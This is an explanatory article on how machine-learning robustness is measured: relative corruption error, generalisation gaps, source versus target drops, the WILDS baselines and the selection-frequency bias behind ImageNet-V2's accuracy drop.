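Some benchmarks compare each model's errors with those of a fixed reference model. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are much more damaging than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

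corruption error = model's error on corrupted images / AlexNet's error on the same images

relative corruption error = rise in the model's error from clean to corrupted images / the same rise for AlexNet

Both formulas average the errors over the five severities. Averaging each formula's results over all 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE. AlexNet scores 100% on both by definition, and lower is better.

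| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The mCE depends only on how many corrupted images a model gets wrong, so a better classifier can improve it even if corruption raises its error by just as much. The relative mCE subtracts the clean error, but this can make a model with a high clean error look better. AlexNet has the worst clean error in the table and makes the most errors on corrupted images, yet its relative mCE is better than those of VGG-11 and both ResNets. On JPEG images, AlexNet's error is 60.7% and ResNet-50's is about 47%. But AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, so its error rose by only 17 percentage points, while ResNet-50's rose by 23. ResNet-50 therefore has a relative corruption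 error of 132% on JPEG images, even though it classifies them better than AlexNet does. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 classes would have a relative mCE of 0, because its error would be the same on clean and corrupted images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich inferred from the relative mCE that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed" between AlexNet and ResNet. That conclusion depends on the scale used. Multiplying the published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives each network's average accuracy on corrupted images. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to about 39%.

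| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 35 points | 37 points |
| Percentage drop | 63% | 49% |
| Error ratio | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Log-odds difference | 1.58 | 1.60 |

The log-odds difference supports their conclusion almost exactly. The percentage drop shows a clear improvement, but the error ratio shows a clear decline. Regardless of the scale, ResNet-50 classifies nearly twice as many corrupted images correctly.

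For a single corruption, dividing by a reference model's result can't change the order of the models, because it divides every model's result by the same number. If C is the reference for the three invented models, the corruption errors of A, B and C are 25%, 54% and 100%, which is the same order as their OOD errors. Their relative corruption errors are 111%, 133% and 100%, which is the same order as their absolute drops.

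When a relative score is averaged over several corruptions, the reference model determines how much weight each corruption gets. Gaussian noise raises AlexNet's error by 45 points and a change in brightness raises it by 13, so an extra point of error from brightness counts about three and a half times as much in the relative mCE as one from Gaussian noise. Elastic distortion and JPEG compression also raise AlexNet's error comparatively little, and ResNet-50 has its worst results on them. If these two were removed from the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's relative mCE would be 99.8%, slightly better than AlexNet's.

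Readers also have to check what a paper means by these names. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) keeps the formulas but allows any reference model. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021), the "relative mCE" is the rise in error, with no reference model. The "relative corruption error" in the study of tissue images is the error ratio. For model A, with C as the reference where one is needed, the three definitions give 1.11, 10 points and 3.0.

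*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the paths of moving objects, separates overall performance from the performance lost under shift. Its "quality" score divides the error of a naive baseline by the model's error. Its "stability" score replaces the naive baseline with the same kind of model trained and tested without the shift, so this score is the inverse of an error ratio. A model that is equally bad with and without the shift scores well on stability but poorly on quality.

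Another approach uses only each model's rank. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) subtracts a model's rank on clean images from its rank on noisy ones, so a negative value means the model moved up. This avoids the choice of scale but discards the size of the loss. A, B and C are in the same order on both tests, so all three have a rank difference of zero. The result also depends on which other models are in the comparison, and the best model on clean images cannot move up.

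### Small gaps with poor scores

The most serious misuse of a gap is to treat it as a goal in itself. This problem is well known in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Researchers often train an agent on some levels of a game and test it on others. The generalisation gap is then usually the average training reward minus the average test reward. Like a classifier that only guesses, an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes.

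The survey also says the gap can matter because the games in a benchmark are often very different from the eventual application, so the exact test score may matter less than whether performance holds up on new levels. Someone might then prefer an agent with a lower test score and a smaller gap. The survey still recommends judging agents mainly by their test performance, with the gap as an additional measure.

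A method can reduce the gap and still have poor test scores. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 games and compared several ways of choosing which level to practise next. One method favoured levels that were hard to identify from the agent's internal representation, to discourage it from memorising a separate solution for each level. As intended, a simple classifier could identify the level only 19% of the time, compared with 49% when the agent practised all levels equally. This method also reduced the gap the most, but it had the worst test scores because the agents had learned less.

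As training data grows, the gap can also shrink without any benefit to the user. Garcin and colleagues increased the number of training levels in the game Miner. When agents practised all levels equally, their test scores rose and the gap fell. With a method that favoured levels where the agent predicted its reward poorly, the gap also fell, but mainly because scores on the training levels dropped.

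Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a second measure for such cases. Their agents had to find a goal in a maze while seeing only the adjacent tiles. In the 512 original training levels, green moss was more common near the goal and orange lava was more common far from it. Some training methods generated additional mazes that did not follow this pattern. Agents trained this way did poorly on both the original levels and the held-out ones, so their gaps were small, but they tended to do well on the mazes generated for their own training. Garcin and colleagues call this over-generalisation, since the agents had learned to solve mazes outside the intended task at the expense of those within it. They defined an over-generalisation gap:

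over-generalisation gap = average reward on the levels the agent practised − average reward on the original training levels

The first average weights each level by how often the training method selects it. Suppose an agent averages 0.80 on the levels it practised, 0.30 on the original training levels and 0.28 on held-out levels. The ordinary gap is 0.02 and the over-generalisation gap is 0.50. Their sum, 0.52, is the difference between the agent's scores on the practised levels and the held-out ones.

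*DRED* calls the same measure "ShiftGap". In Miner, it closely matched the difference in training scores between the two methods of choosing levels. However, the measure depends on rewards being comparable across levels, and like the ordinary gap, it is close to zero for an agent that does badly everywhere.

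## Which in-distribution score to use as the baseline

Every measure of the generalisation gap compares the OOD score with one of several possible ID scores. The usual choice is the same model's score on held-out source data. This comparison keeps the model fixed but changes the test data, so a lower OOD score may reflect either a failure to generalise or harder examples.

Researchers can separate these explanations by training a second model on data from the new source and testing both models on the same new examples. If those examples are simply hard, both models will score similarly low.

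### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, named the two comparisons. In their terms, a model moves from a source domain, which supplied its training data, to a target domain. Three scores describe the move:

- SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source.
- ST is the score of that same model on the target.
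- TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target.

The two drops, and the difference between their baselines, are

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

in-domain difference = SS − TT

and it follows that

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

The source drop is the usual generalisation gap. The in-domain difference doesn't involve ST, so it would be the same however well the source-trained model performed on the target.

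Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. A model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so its source drop is 15 points on each. A model trained on B scores 80 there, 5 points more than the model from A. But a model trained on C scores only 70 there, 5 points less than the model from A, so it is hard to say that the model from A failed to generalise to C. Adding two shifts that start from C gives all four combinations of signs for the source drop and the difference from the model trained on the target domain.

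| Move | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Classic |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 | Observed |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 | −20 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 | −10 | No challenge |

The names refer to what someone can observe without labelled training data from the target, which is only the source drop. From C to A, the score rises by 15 points, so nothing seems wrong, even though a model trained on A would score 5 points higher still.

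### Five baselines in WILDS

Koh and colleagues make the same argument about their WILDS datasets. In one of these, GlobalWheat, a model has to find wheat heads in photographs of fields. The training fields are in Europe and the test fields are in North America and Australia. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. If the test fields were denser, even a model trained on them would score lower there. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the ID score on the target distribution whenever possible. They describe five ways to obtain an ID score.

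| Setting | Training data | Test data for the ID score | Same test distribution as the OOD score? | Labelled target data needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target | Target | Yes | As much as the source training set |
| Mixed-to-test | Source and target | Target | Yes | A moderate amount |
| Train-to-train | Source | Held-out source | No | None |
| Average | Source | All groups together, while the OOD score is for the worst group | No | None |
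| Random split | Source and target, shuffled together | The same shuffled mixture | No | Whatever the shuffle puts in the training set |

*Test-to-test* gives the TT score for the target drop. For a fair comparison, the target training set must be as large as the source one, because a model trained on fewer examples would score lower for that reason alone. The WILDS training sets contain most of the available data, so Koh and colleagues could not use this setting for any of their ten datasets.

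*Mixed-to-test* is their substitute. They typically replace some of the source training examples with target examples, which keeps the training set about the same size, and test on the remaining target examples. The resulting score may be lower than TT because the model has to fit both domains instead of specialising in one, but a good score shows that one model can do well on both. Koh and colleagues left a dataset on how proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell out of WILDS partly because they could not train a model that did well on all the cell types at once, even with examples of each.

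*Train-to-train* is the usual baseline and takes the least compute, since the same model supplies both scores. It works best when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random, because the source and target should then be about equally hard. Koh and colleagues rely on this for Py150, a code-completion dataset with thousands of software repositories, and for iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from 323 automatic cameras.

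With only dozens of test cameras, however, random assignment can still produce uneven test sets. The iWildCam model's macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones, was 37.4 on one set of 32 new cameras and 31.0 on another set of 48. Its accuracy was higher on the second set, at 71.6% compared with 62.7% on the first. Koh and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the mix of species and empty frames at each camera. They expect the 16-point ID–OOD gap to remain under a stricter baseline, but did not test this.

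The *average* setting is for subpopulation shift, where the OOD score is the worst group's score and the ID score is the average over the whole population. In a *random split*, researchers pool the source and target data and split them randomly into new training and test sets. The ID score reflects the difficulty of this mixture, so if most of the data come from the source, it mainly reflects the difficulty of the source data.

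### Different quantities in one column

Koh and colleagues list the ID score, OOD score and gap for all ten datasets in one table. These are eight of the rows.

| Dataset and task | OOD score | ID setting | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: find tumours in tissue images | Accuracy at a new hospital | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Py150: complete code | Accuracy on class and method names in new repositories | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
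| GlobalWheat: find wheat heads | Accuracy on new continents | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| RxRx1: identify genetic treatments in images of cells | Accuracy on new experiments | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| FMoW: identify land use from satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region in later years | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: predict the activity of molecules | Average precision on new molecular structures | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
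| CivilComments: detect toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst group | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Amazon: predict star ratings from reviews | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |

The gap for Camelyon17 is a source drop, while the gap for GlobalWheat is close to a target drop and so should contain little of the difference in difficulty between the continents. Ranking the two datasets by these numbers would make the change of hospital look much worse than the change of continent. But when both datasets use the train-to-train baseline, GlobalWheat has the larger gap, at 25.9 points compared with 22.9. With mixed-to-test, its gap is still slightly larger, at 13.7 points compared with 11.9.

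The largest gap in the table is for CivilComments, where the training and test comments come from the same distribution. Koh and colleagues sort the test comments into 16 overlapping groups, according to which of eight identities a comment mentions and whether it is toxic, and use the accuracy on the worst group as the OOD score. The model gets 92.2% of all comments right, but most comments are not toxic, and it is less accurate on toxic ones. Toxic comments that mention less common religions are among its weakest groups. Its accuracy on all toxic comments would be a more informative baseline, because it would show how much of the gap comes from the mention of an identity. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training narrowed the gap from 36.2 points to 20.6, with an average accuracy of 89.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 69.2%. Koh and colleagues add that some groups may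 have noisier labels because people disagree about which comments are toxic. They could not check this with a test-to-test baseline because the groups are too small to train on separately.

For Amazon, even the "ID" score comes from reviewers who are not in the training data. The 71.9% is the model's average accuracy on new reviewers, and the 53.8% is its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile of that group. For reviewers in the training data, accuracy at the 10th percentile is 57.3%, so the change to new reviewers accounts for only 3.5 points of the published 18.1-point gap. Some of the gap is also due to chance, since each reviewer has only 75 test reviews. Koh and colleagues calculate that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, the 10th percentile would still be 65.4%, 6.5 points below the average.

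### The same data with two baselines

For several datasets, Koh and colleagues computed the gap with both the train-to-train and the mixed-to-test baseline.

| Dataset | Train-to-train gap | Mixed-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| GlobalWheat | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| FMoW, worst region | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| RxRx1 | 6.0 | 9.9 |

On GlobalWheat, about half of the source drop remains even for a model that has trained on images of the same fields. Koh and colleagues put half of each test session's images into the mixed training set and tested on the other half. On those remaining images, the model trained in Europe scored 49.6% and the mixed model 63.3%. The European model scored 77.1% on held-out European images, so the source drop is 27.5 points. (The published train-to-train gap is slightly smaller because it uses the full test set.) The target drop accounts for 13.7 of those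 points and the in-domain difference for the other 13.8.

The split varies widely between places. On images from Saskatoon in Canada, the European model scored 77.1%, the same as its in-distribution average, and the mixed model scored 78.3%. In one session at Maricopa in the United States, where the images have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat heads, the European model scored 17.9% and the mixed model only 48.9%. The source drop at Maricopa is 59.2 points, but 28.2 of them remain after training on images from that session.

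The RxRx1 gap is larger with the mixed baseline. The model has to recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, which is harder for some cell types than others. The held-out source images contain slightly more of the hardest type than the target images do, so the train-to-train baseline was too low and understated the drop in performance. This usual baseline can therefore make a gap look too small as well as too large.

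In FMoW, the worst region is Europe in the older satellite images, at about 58% accuracy, and Africa in the newer ones, at 32.3%. The train-to-train gap of 26.0 points therefore compares two different continents. Accuracy on Africa alone fell from 69.1% to 32.3%, or 36.8 points, so using the worst region in each period understates the drop for the people most affected.

For Camelyon17, the mixed gap of 11.9 points is probably smaller than the true target drop. The new hospital had only ten slides, and Koh and colleagues moved just one into the training set so that enough remained for the test. Adding that slide raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, and Koh and colleagues think more slides would probably have raised it further.

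### How closely the held-out data resemble the training data

Even with the train-to-train baseline, researchers have to decide what counts as held-out data. The ID images for Camelyon17 are small patches of tissue from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the score of 93.2% measures how well the model does on unseen parts of slides it trained on. A hospital that supplied training data would care more about the score on its next patient's slide. Testing on held-out slides from the same hospitals would measure that, and if that score were lower, part of the 22.9-point gap would come from the change of slide rather than the change of hospital.

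RxRx1 has a similar problem. The laboratory photographed each well of cells at two sites, and the ID test images show the second site of wells whose first site was in the training set. Some of the ID score may therefore come from recognising the well rather than the treatment's effect. The mixed-to-test baseline doesn't solve this, because Koh and colleagues built it by moving images of one site from each test well into the training set.

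PovertyMap is a dataset for estimating wealth from satellite images. In the original study of this data, training and test images never covered the same ground. Koh and colleagues instead split the images from the training countries at random, so some held-out images overlap with training images and the model can benefit from memorising places. They attribute their much larger drop in performance on new countries to this difference in splitting. They consider the random split reasonable because a model with more data from a country will in practice have seen more of its area. For a user who needs estimates for unsurveyed places within the training countries, the original split gives the better baseline.

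### A disparity that remained after retraining

A test-to-test comparison can also show that a difference between groups doesn't come from a lack of training data. Koh and colleagues give an example using records from New York's stop-and-frisk policy, which they oppose as racially discriminatory. The records cover pedestrians whom the police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. A logistic regression model used what the officer knew before the stop to predict whether the person had one.

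The researchers set the model's threshold so that it flagged 60% of all the people with weapons, then measured its precision for each group, meaning the share of flagged people in that group who had a weapon. They trained one version of the model on stops of all pedestrians and another on an equal number of stops of Black pedestrians only.

| Training data | Precision, Black | Precision, Hispanic | Precision, White |
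|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 13.5% | 18.3% | 36.2% |
| Black pedestrians only | 13.1% | 17.4% | 36.0% |

If White pedestrians are the baseline, Black pedestrians have a gap of 22.7 points. Training only on Black pedestrians did not improve precision for them (the target drop is −0.4 points), so the gap does not show that the model had learned patterns that apply mainly to White people. Similarly, precision in the Bronx, the lowest of any borough, was 7.5% with general training and 7.4% with training on the Bronx alone. Black and Hispanic people also made up more than 90% of the stops, so the groups with low precision were not rare in the training data.

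Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Precision also depends on the share of stopped people who have weapons, which was five times lower for Black people than for White people. More data of the same kind would change neither the noise nor this share. A method for handling distribution shift would be the wrong remedy, however large the gap looks, so Koh and colleagues left the dataset out of WILDS.

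### Baselines that the model cannot reach

A gap can suggest how much room there is for improvement, but only if the baseline is attainable. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a set of ten benchmarks for time-series data, includes an artificial dataset where the attainable score is known. Each signal has a low-frequency peak and a high-frequency peak, and the model has to assign the signal to one of two classes. The high-frequency peak indicates the correct class 75% of the time in every domain. The low-frequency peak indicates the correct class 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

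A model trained in the ordinary way learns to use the low-frequency peak, which is correct for 85% of the training signals, and scores about 10% on the test domain. The size of the gap depends on the baseline, as these figures calculated from the dataset's design show.

| Baseline | Best rule to learn | ID score | OOD score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test on the two training domains | Follow the low-frequency peak | 85% | 10% | 75 points |
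| Train on an equal mix of all three domains | Follow the high-frequency peak | 75% | 10% | 65 points |
| Train and test on the test domain | Do the opposite of the low-frequency peak | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

The gap of 75 points is misleading because no rule can reach 85% on the test domain and still work on the training domains. The best rule for all three domains uses the high-frequency peak and gets 75% on each. A model trained on a mix of the domains learns that rule, because the low-frequency peak is right only 60% of the time on average. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues intend their gaps to reflect the best attainable performance on the test domain. They list an ID score of 74.5%, an OOD score of 9.8% and a gap of 64.7 points.

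The last row also shows a weakness of the target drop. A model trained on the test domain can learn that the low-frequency peak is now usually wrong and use this in its predictions, but a model trained without labels from that domain cannot learn it. The target drop of 80 points therefore includes 15 points that a perfectly robust model would also lose.

Mixing the domains doesn't always prevent this. In another of their artificial datasets, a model watches short videos of coloured digits and has to say whether the sum of each digit and the one before it is odd or even. The colour matches the label 90% of the time on the first labelled frame, 80% on the second and 10% on the third, while the digits match it 75% of the time. The listed ID score is 89.4%, well above the 75% that the digits alone allow. The model probably learned to reverse the colours on the last frame, which would give it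 about 90% there. The listed gap is 79.3 points, but a model that relied on the digits could close only about 65 of them.

### The two drops in 14,000 shifts

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on a large scale. They assembled seven language tasks, each with five or six domains. In sentiment analysis, for example, the domains are reviews of airlines and of five kinds of product, such as books and appliances. Within a task, every domain has the same amount of labelled training data, so each can be the source or the target. They tested 21 models in more than 14,000 shifts. They fine-tuned some models, training them further on examples from the source domain. Others were large language models, up to GPT-4, that saw only a few worked examples in the prompt. For these few-shot models, a shift means the worked examples come from a different domain than the question.

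For the fine-tuned models, the table shows how much each drop varied across the shifts and the share of that variation that the in-domain difference statistically accounts for (R²).

| Task | Source drop, standard deviation | Target drop, standard deviation | Source drop, share explained | Target drop, share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 3.62 | 3.33 | 34% | 8% |
| Natural language inference | 3.06 | 1.29 | 83% | 6% |
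| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 7.09 | 6.53 | 27% | 12% |
| Question answering | 3.71 | 2.07 | 75% | 14% |
| Question generation | 2.29 | 0.46 | 96% | 2% |
| Summarisation | 1.91 | 0.65 | 95% | 58% |
| Title generation | 2.70 | 1.47 | 92% | 60% |

The source drop varies more than the target drop in all seven tasks, and in five of them the in-domain difference explains at least three quarters of its variation. The clearest case is question generation, where fine-tuned T5-Large averaged 77.4 within domains and 77.2 across them. Changing the domain made almost no difference on average, but the model's worst source drop was 4.3 points and its worst target drop was 1.2. A researcher who tested only the shift with the 4.3-point drop and used the usual baseline would have reported a robustness problem that hardly existed.

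In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where the model has to find which features of a product or service a review praises or criticises, the two drops agree much more closely. RoBERTa-Large, one of the fine-tuned models, averaged 73.3 within domains and 49.4 across them. Its worst source drop was 35 points and its worst target drop was 32, so a real failure to generalise like this one shows up with either baseline.

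The few-shot models show the opposite on the same task. The standard deviation was 22.7 points for their source drops and 4.6 points for their target drops, and the in-domain difference explained 99% of the variation in the source drop. A few worked examples from the wrong domain did little harm, so the source drop mostly reflected which domain was harder.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both drops, and that the target drop is preferable if they can report only one. They also suspect that the field has exaggerated how fragile language models are. Many studies test models on deliberately difficult datasets and report only the source drop, which is large whenever the target is much harder than the source.

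### Is the target drop the better measure?

Calderon and colleagues support their preference with several findings. The target drop varies less, the in-domain difference explains less of it, and a model's score on a new domain is more closely related to TT than to SS. But as they note, these findings are equivalent. If every domain is a source and a target equally often, SS and TT have the same variance, and therefore

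variance of source drop − variance of target drop = 2 × [covariance(TT, ST) − covariance(SS, ST)]

So the target drop varies less exactly when ST follows TT more closely than it follows SS. The findings are therefore one piece of evidence that, in these tasks, the score depends more on where the model is tested than on where it was trained.

That need not hold elsewhere, because the in-domain difference doesn't always measure difficulty. Suppose two hospitals have equally hard test images, but one labelled its training data carefully and the other carelessly. A model trained at the careful hospital scores 90 there and 85 at the other one. A model trained at the careless hospital scores 80 there and 75 at the careful one. The source drop is 5 in both directions. The target drops are −5 and 15, because they compare each model with one trained on better or worse labels, so the source drop is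 the accurate measure in this case.

Calderon and colleagues gave every domain the same amount of training data, which removes one cause of such differences but not the others. Their results suggest that the target drop is also related to the in-domain difference. In summarisation and title generation, the in-domain difference explains more than half of the variation in the target drop. The two have rank correlations of −0.61 and −0.78, so target drops tended to be larger when the target was the easier domain.

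The target drop also depends on how much labelled target data the researchers have. Suppose a model trained elsewhere scores 75% on images from a new clinic. A model trained on 1,000 of the clinic's own images might score 70%, one trained on 10,000 might score 80%, and one trained on 100,000 might score 88%. The target drop would be −5, 5 or 13 points, although the model from elsewhere and the test are the same in each case. A target drop is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report the sizes of both training sets. If few labelled target examples are available, a small or negative target drop may only mean that the comparison model was poor.

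The better measure also depends on the question. If the clinic bought the model because of its 90% score elsewhere, the source drop is the relevant measure. Staff will see accuracy 15 points lower than they expected, and they have to plan for those errors whether or not the images are unusually hard. If the clinic is deciding whether to label 10,000 of its own images and train a new model, the target drop of 5 points is the gain it can expect. Someone who wants to know whether the original model failed to generalise needs both numbers and some evidence that the two training sets are of similar quality.

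Averaging over many shifts makes the choice of baseline unimportant only when the source and target domains have the same average in-domain score, because the average source drop minus the average target drop equals the difference between those two averages. The averages are equal if every domain serves as source and target equally often. For example, suppose models trained on domains A and B score 90 and 60 in-domain, the model from A scores 50 on B, and the model from B scores 70 on A. The source drops are 40 and −10, and the target drops are 10 and 20, so both average 15.

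| Move | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 40 | 10 |
| B to A | −10 | 20 |
| Average | 15 | 15 |

The equality holds for absolute drops but not for percentage drops. Dividing each drop by its own baseline gives an average of 13.9% for the source drop and 19.4% for the target drop.

Few benchmarks meet the condition. Most have one training set and one or more test sets, so the in-domain difference doesn't cancel out. In the thought experiment, a benchmark with A as the training set and B and C as the test sets would have an average source drop of 15 points and an average target drop of zero. Many test sets, including those built to replicate an existing test, are also far too small to train a comparison model on, so researchers have to estimate their difficulty in other ways.

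## When the shifted test set is simply harder

ImageNet-V2, a replica of the ImageNet test set, has ten images for each of its 1,000 classes. That is enough to test a classifier but far too few to train one, so nobody can compute a target drop on it. Yu and colleagues point to other test sets without training data of their own, such as ObjectNet, which researchers use to test ready-made ImageNet models. The in-domain difference is unknown for all of these test sets.

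### A replica on which every model scored lower

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNet-V2 to check whether a decade of work on one test set had produced models that did well only on that set. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. Their candidate images came from Flickr, like the originals, and from a similar period. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then saw grids of 48 images and selected the ones that showed a given class.

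The share of workers who select an image is its *selection frequency*. An image with a low selection frequency is probably confusing or mislabelled. Recht and colleagues had at least ten workers judge each image and mixed original ImageNet images into the grids. They then chose ten new images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 points lower. The log-odds differences in this table are calculated from the published accuracies.

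| Model | Original test | ImageNet-V2 | Absolute drop | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, an older method without neural networks | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 0.53 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.62 |

The log-odds differences are similar for very weak and very strong models. The Rasch model predicts this pattern if the new images are all harder by about the same amount. However, a failure to generalise that all the models share would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

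### Three parts of the drop

Recht and colleagues imagine an unlimited population of images behind each test set and split the drop into three parts:

adaptivity gap = score on the original test − score on the original population

distribution gap = score on the original population − score on the new population

sampling gap = score on the new population − score on the new test

The three parts add up to the whole drop. Recht and colleagues call the last one the "generalization gap", yet another use of that name.

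The sampling gap is the effect of chance in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most one point, and even the 99.99% margin is at most two, so chance can't explain an 11-point drop.

The adaptivity gap arises when researchers tune models on the test images, which inflates the original score. Later models have had more of this tuning, so their advantage should shrink on new images. Instead, each additional point on the original test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against the most worrying kind of overfitting, but tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount. Ruling that out would take a second random sample from the original collection, and Recht and colleagues know of none.

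That leaves the distribution gap, for which they also have direct evidence. They drew three versions of the new test set from the same Flickr images and removed mislabelled images from each by hand.

| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
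| The ten most frequently selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of test set version changes accuracy by about 14 points, which is roughly the gap between the worst and best neural networks Recht and colleagues tested, excluding AlexNet and similar networks. They concluded that the models fail to generalise to slightly harder images.

But the matched version, which people usually mean by ImageNet-V2, should not have been harder. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the new ones looked slightly easier.

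### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself had made the new test set harder. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible annotators who would select it, and ten annotators give only a rough estimate of that share. For any one image, the errors would average to zero over repeated estimates, but they don't average to zero across images that were chosen using those estimates.

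Suppose an image from Flickr and an image from ImageNet both have an estimated frequency of 75%. Most Flickr candidates have low true frequencies because nobody has filtered them yet, so the Flickr image's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The ImageNet image comes from a collection that annotators had already filtered, so its true frequency is probably higher. The Flickr image is therefore harder on average, even though the estimates match.

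Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads all ten times, about one in a thousand. The recorded flips of these coins are identical to those of pile A. Only new flips would show that they land heads half the time. Similarly, the averages of 0.73 and 0.71 could not reveal the problem, because the 0.73 came from the same estimates used to select the images.

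They also work out the size of the bias in a simplified model. The true frequencies of the Flickr images follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. Those of the ImageNet images follow one with parameters α + 1 and β. If *n* annotators judge each image, the true frequencies in the replica follow a mixture of the two:

replica = n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr

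With α = β = 2, the average true frequency is 50% for Flickr and 60% for ImageNet. With ten annotators, the replica is 10/14 ImageNet and 4/14 Flickr, so its average true frequency is 57.1%. The estimates used for the matching have an average of 60%. More annotators would shrink this difference, but no finite number would remove it.

To measure the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so ImageNet-V2, which had appeared to be two points higher, was more than four points lower. Both averages were higher than in the first experiment, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid the workers more and screened them. The annotators did not know which dataset an image came from, so these changes are unlikely to have favoured either dataset.

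The first experiment's own data show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. They also matched images using five annotators' judgements, which overestimated the average selection frequency by two to three points relative to the remaining judgements of the same images.

### From 11.7 points to 3.6

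The next step was to estimate how much of the drop in accuracy came from the lower selection frequencies. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of clear images right and 60% of doubtful ones. If 80% of the original images and 60% of the new ones are clear, it scores 84% on the original images and 78% on the new ones. Reweighting the new images so that clear ones carry 80% of the weight raises the score on them to 84%, so the difference in clarity explains the whole six-point drop.

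Engstrom and colleagues did this with the full range of selection frequencies. The average drop before any correction was 11.7 points.

| Method | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| Reweight by the estimates from 40 annotators | 5.7 points |
| Also correct for the bias left in those estimates, judging by how the result changes when one annotator is left out (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| Model the true frequencies and the annotators' random errors explicitly | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

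Even 40 annotators give noisy estimates, so simple reweighting repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. Under the explicit model, selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. This result depends on the assumed shape of the distributions, but Engstrom and colleagues got similar results with more and less flexible models.

The remaining 3.6 points still include any adaptivity gap, so they are not a pure measure of failure to generalise either. The correction weakens the evidence against such a gap, because a one-point gain on the original test now corresponds to a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one.

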